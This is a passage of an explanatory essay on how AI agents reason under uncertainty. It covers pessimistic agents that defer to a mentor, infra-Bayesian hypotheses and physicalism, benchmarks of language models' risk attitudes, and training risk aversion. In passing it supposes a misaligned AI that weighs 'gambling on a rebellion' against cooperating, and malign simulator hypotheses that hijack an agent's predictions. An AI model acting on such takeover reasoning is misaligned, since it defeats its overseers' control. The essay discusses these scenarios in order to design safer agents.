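But the class can exclude even very simple worlds. Suppose a sequence repeats 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 forever, and the agent's trees look back only three bits. After three 1s, the next bit is equally often 0 or 1, so the agent's probability for each stays near 1/2 however long it watches. A tree with one more bit of memory would predict perfectly. Designers can lengthen the memory, but a full tree that looks back 50 bits distinguishes about 10¹⁵ cases, and the agent will never see most of them.

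*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* treats this mismatch as permanent. However much memory an agent gains, the environment containing the agent has more, so the agent should keep adapting and not expect to settle on a final answer. The paper proposes a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's behavior is complex but the agent can predict it from experience. An agent that stops learning scores lower. In the experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, a simpler kind, sustained more of it as they grew. The measure doesn't include external reward, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is useful.

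Constant adaptation also makes an agent less accurate when the world is stable. Suppose an agent estimates how often a coin lands heads by giving each toss 1% less weight than the one after it. If someone swaps the coin, the estimate catches up within a few hundred tosses. But with a fair coin that is never swapped, the estimate keeps wandering and is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points. An agent that weighted a million tosses equally would typically be off by 0.05 points.

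### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

An agent can also keep a large class of hypotheses and choose more cautiously among them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that ranks its hypotheses by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold β. It ignores the rest and picks the policy π that maximizes

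min V(π, ν), over the hypotheses ν it has kept.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.1. The agent is 98% sure that lever B always yields 1, and assigns the other 2% to the hypothesis that pulling B ends all reward. An agent that maximizes expected reward pulls B, which it values at 0.98. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent also pulls B, because the probability of the favorable hypothesis alone exceeds β. With β = 0.99, it must also keep the bad hypothesis. The worst case for B is then 0, so the agent pulls A and gives up an expected reward of 0.88 per step.

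A mugger's story is far too improbable to be among the hypotheses the agent keeps. Cohen and Hutter also prove the more general result that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to specify the event, so this could protect against disasters nobody has thought of.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it relies on a mentor, as does the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed. The pessimistic agent eventually matches or surpasses its mentor and almost never asks for help. To decide when to ask, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. It hands over control if the mentor's expected value under those hypotheses exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case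 value is zero. Computing the agent's choices is intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which a more extreme kind of pessimism did more harm than good.

This rule only partly solves the problem of an incomplete hypothesis class, because the proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. If every hypothesis overlooks a danger, the worst of them overlooks it too. The rule also relies on the agent's probabilities. In the invented camera example, where the malign hypothesis led by 50 bits, an agent with β = 0.99 would drop the intended hypothesis and keep only the malign one.

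### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, lets a hypothesis specify a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis gives one such set for each action. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and may pick a different one each time in response to what the agent has done. The hypothesis is true as long as every distribution nature picks is in the set.

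A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a household robot might have exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave. The agent values an action a under hypothesis M at its lowest expected reward, so the best it can guarantee is

max over a of [min over μ in M(a) of E_μ(reward)].

Suppose an agent's hypothesis is that a coin's probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.7. This is true of a fair coin, which made a Bayesian whose only hypotheses were 1/4 and 3/4 switch between them forever. If the agent earns 1 for each correct guess, guessing heads guarantees at least 0.4 per toss on average and guessing tails guarantees at least 0.3, so it guesses heads.

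The same caution makes it refuse to pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, even if the real probability of heads is 0.55 and the bet would gain 0.10 on average. It also refuses to pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 on tails. But it would buy both bets together for 0.90, because one of them is certain to pay 1.

The agent also has to learn which hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what a true hypothesis guarantees. In environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove a bound on regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the previous bound grew with the two-thirds power. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 for the old one. If several hypotheses are true, the agent eventually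 does about as well as the best of their guarantees, so including a vague hypothesis doesn't stop it from using a more precise one.

But a guaranteed reward can be a low standard for measuring regret. If a coin lands heads 40% of the time and the agent has no sharper hypothesis, it can guess heads forever and earn 0.4 per toss with no regret, although guessing tails would earn 0.6. A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight, but in some environments of this kind, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The new algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound. Some hypothesis in the class must still be true, though this is much easier to arrange when hypotheses can be vague.

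### Finding the agent in the world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy introduced in 2021, is meant to remove the advantage that simulated worlds get from being easy to read. A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs instead of the agent's observations, so it needs no rule for finding the agent's sensor. The agent knows its own source code, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform identifies which programs the physical world is running, including the agent's own.

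In the camera example, the intended hypothesis used 100 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to find and read the camera. A physicalist version would need only the 100. The malign hypothesis also needs at least 100 bits for its own laws, so it would lose its advantage. It could still be favored if its laws were shorter than ours.

Wei Dai's version of the attack, in which the simulators live under our own laws of physics, needs a different answer. One physicalist hypothesis can contain the original agent and all its copies, so the agent doesn't have to guess which of them it is. It considers what its choice would do everywhere its program runs. A million copies would then affect its choice only if its goals depended on what happened to them.

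The theory restricts what an agent can value. The agent's utility has to depend on which programs run, and running one more can never lower it. Such an agent could not regard a simulation of someone suffering as worse than no simulation. The theory also defines an ideal agent, like AIXI, rather than an algorithm that anyone can run.

### How language models respond to gambles

Developers don't write an explicit prior or utility function into a language model, so researchers have to infer its attitude to risk from its answers. No solid study appears to have tested how language models choose between a modest sure gain and a tiny chance of a vast one.

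In the closest experiment, reported in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. The median bid was $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). Only two or three models gave an infinite price, but five did when first asked for the expected value.

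These low bids don't seem to come from a ceiling on value. Another version of the game stopped after 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21, and Huang and colleagues judged that 25 or 26 of the models followed this calculation. The full game always pays at least as much as the shortened one, so a model that offers $10 for the full game and $21 for the short one is bidding more for the worse game. When the prompt specified how much money the player had, 13 of the 28 models bid all or nearly all of it, or an infinite amount.

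Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested nine models on choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In one experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. The researchers found the sure amount at which each model switched, and compared it with the expected value:

| Model | Discount accepted at $10 | Discount accepted at $10 million |
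|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Less than 4% | Less than 4% |

At the highest stakes, Opus 5 would therefore accept about $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff would accept a 13% discount at any scale, and its utility has no ceiling. If Sonnet 5's discount stayed at 24% for ever larger sums, its choices would imply a ceiling on its utility, but nobody has tested whether the discount stays that high. Even-odds gambles also can't show how a model treats tiny probabilities, and Mikaelson and colleagues say these still need study.

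### Training a ceiling

Some researchers want to give models a ceiling deliberately. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value extra resources less and less. A misaligned AI with such preferences might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, test this using the target utility

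u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is the gain in dollars.

This utility function never rises above zero, so a 10% chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most about $10.54. A one-in-a-million chance is worth at most about a hundredth of a cent.

But the function has no lower bound. An agent with this utility would pay up to $79 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,400. In one test question, the first option offers an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and the second a 78% chance of winning $890,000. Under either option, the agent loses $70,000 if it doesn't win. The target agent takes the first option because a loss is less likely, and gives up about $665,000 in expected winnings.

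Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the cautious option in about 2% of the largest gambles. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations to 39%. Some caution carried over to much larger stakes, but even the best-trained models took the risky option about a third of the time.

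In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to match a written description of a character that is "risk-averse, not timid". The two Gemma models became nearly as cautious as models with the description in their prompt, while the two Qwen models changed much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined to favor immediate rewards over later ones.
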